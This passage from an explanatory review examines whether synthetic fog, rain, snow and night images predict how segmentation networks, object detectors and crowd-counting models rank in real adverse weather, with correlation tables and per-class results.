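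The direction of the error changes with the condition, so no single correction would fix both fog and night. According to the graphs, models score from about 50 to 80 on real fog but only about 40 to 50 on generated fog, so generated fog looks far too hard. At night, they score from near 0 to 40 on real images and from about 20 to 50 on generated ones, so the weakest models look much better than they are.

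Some of the lost points may come from the generator rather than the weather. If the label map marks a fence but the generator draws a hedge, a segmentation network that correctly labels the hedge loses points on those pixels. Scoring the models on generated clear-weather streets would show how many points they lose this way.

The four snow scores also show that a correlation across different types of model can be high even when the test can't separate models of the same type. MobileNet and DeepLab are convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SegFormer and SETR are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. A test that gave both convolutional networks the same score and both transformers the same higher score would have a correlation of 0.94 with the real snow scores. The same rule gives 0.96 for the seven models, four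 convolutional and three transformers, whose real night scores Loiseau and colleagues list.

This rule would do less well on the full set of 40, which is more varied. Still, part of the high correlations probably reflects a difference between families that most developers already know about. Calculating the correlation within each family would be more informative for someone choosing between two transformers. Loiseau and colleagues find that larger and stronger versions within a family do better on both generated and real images, but a developer could have guessed that order from network size.

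### People and cars rank less reliably than averages

A ranking can be good by mIoU but poor for the objects that matter most. In the supplement's per-class results with the default generator, the correlations for people in fog, rain and snow are lower than those for mIoU.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over classes | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Car | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
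| Rider | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Sidewalk | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Sky | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

By the same conversion as before, a correlation of 0.52 means that 67% of model pairs are ranked in the right order. A developer who used generated rain to choose between two random models for labeling pedestrians would therefore pick the worse one about one time in three. Generated fog images barely predict how models rank on labeling riders of bicycles and motorcycles in real fog.

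Low values can have causes other than poor synthetic images. Most networks probably label the sky well in real rain, as GCNet did in Tijink and colleagues' test, so there is little difference between models to predict. Riders are rare and cover few pixels, so chance has a large effect on their scores.

### Object detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this comparison for object detectors by testing many models trained on clear-weather images in both synthetic and real adverse weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests many detectors but none in real weather, which it lists as a limitation. Its claim that corruptions can stand in for real weather is based on the segmentation results.

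In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on ACDC but not on synthetic weather. They trained the detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K. The table gives mAP at 50% overlap for cars, buses, trucks and people, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | Clear BDD100K | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
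| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

The five detectors rank the same in fog as in clear weather, and in rain and snow the only change is that Faster R-CNN overtakes YOLOv8n. A synthetic test could hardly predict these rankings better than the clear scores do, so these detectors would be a poor way to evaluate such a test. The correlation between the clear and rain scores is 0.99, but it falls to 0.84 without DETR, whose scores are very low. A useful trial would need more detectors with similar clear scores, because real weather might reorder them.

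In ACDC's fog, pedestrian scores fell by 9% to 13% in relative terms, but bus scores rose for every detector, and the averages in the fog column make the fog look harmless. The fog images contain only 23 buses, yet these determine a quarter of each detector's average, so a few easy buses can cancel out the drop for pedestrians.

Drone images may offer the quickest way to properly compare model rankings on synthetic and real weather. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of search-and-rescue detectors under synthetic corruptions, mentions HazyDet, a dataset that pairs synthetic haze with real foggy drone photographs. Researchers could take a few dozen detectors trained on clear images, score them on both parts of HazyDet, and check whether their real-fog scores correlate more strongly with their synthetic-haze scores than with their clear-image scores.

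### Weather fitted to real image statistics

Tuning synthetic weather until its images statistically resemble real ones may be better than using arbitrary severity levels. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, did this for crowd-counting software. They measured the contrast, brightness and colour saturation of real rainy and snowy photographs in a crowd dataset, then set the strength of their synthetic rain streaks and snow particles to keep the resulting images within those ranges.

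This rules out some absurd images, such as those where snow turns half the picture white, which never happens in real snowy photographs. It doesn't match a snowfall rate, and two images with the same average brightness and saturation can have very different numbers of heads hidden. Hasan and Peng call the benchmark a controlled stress test and warn that its model rankings may not carry over to real photographs, partly because synthetic images may favour some models over others. They leave tests on naturally degraded images to future work.

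Their scores also show that a high correlation does not guarantee that the same model stays best. They tested 26 counting models on 23 corruptions, only a few of which are weather. On ShanghaiTech A, one of their four datasets, their scores give a correlation of 0.93 between a model's error on clean images and its average error on corrupted ones. Yet PET, the most accurate model on the clean images, came fifth on the corrupted ones. The most accurate model also changed on two of the other three datasets.
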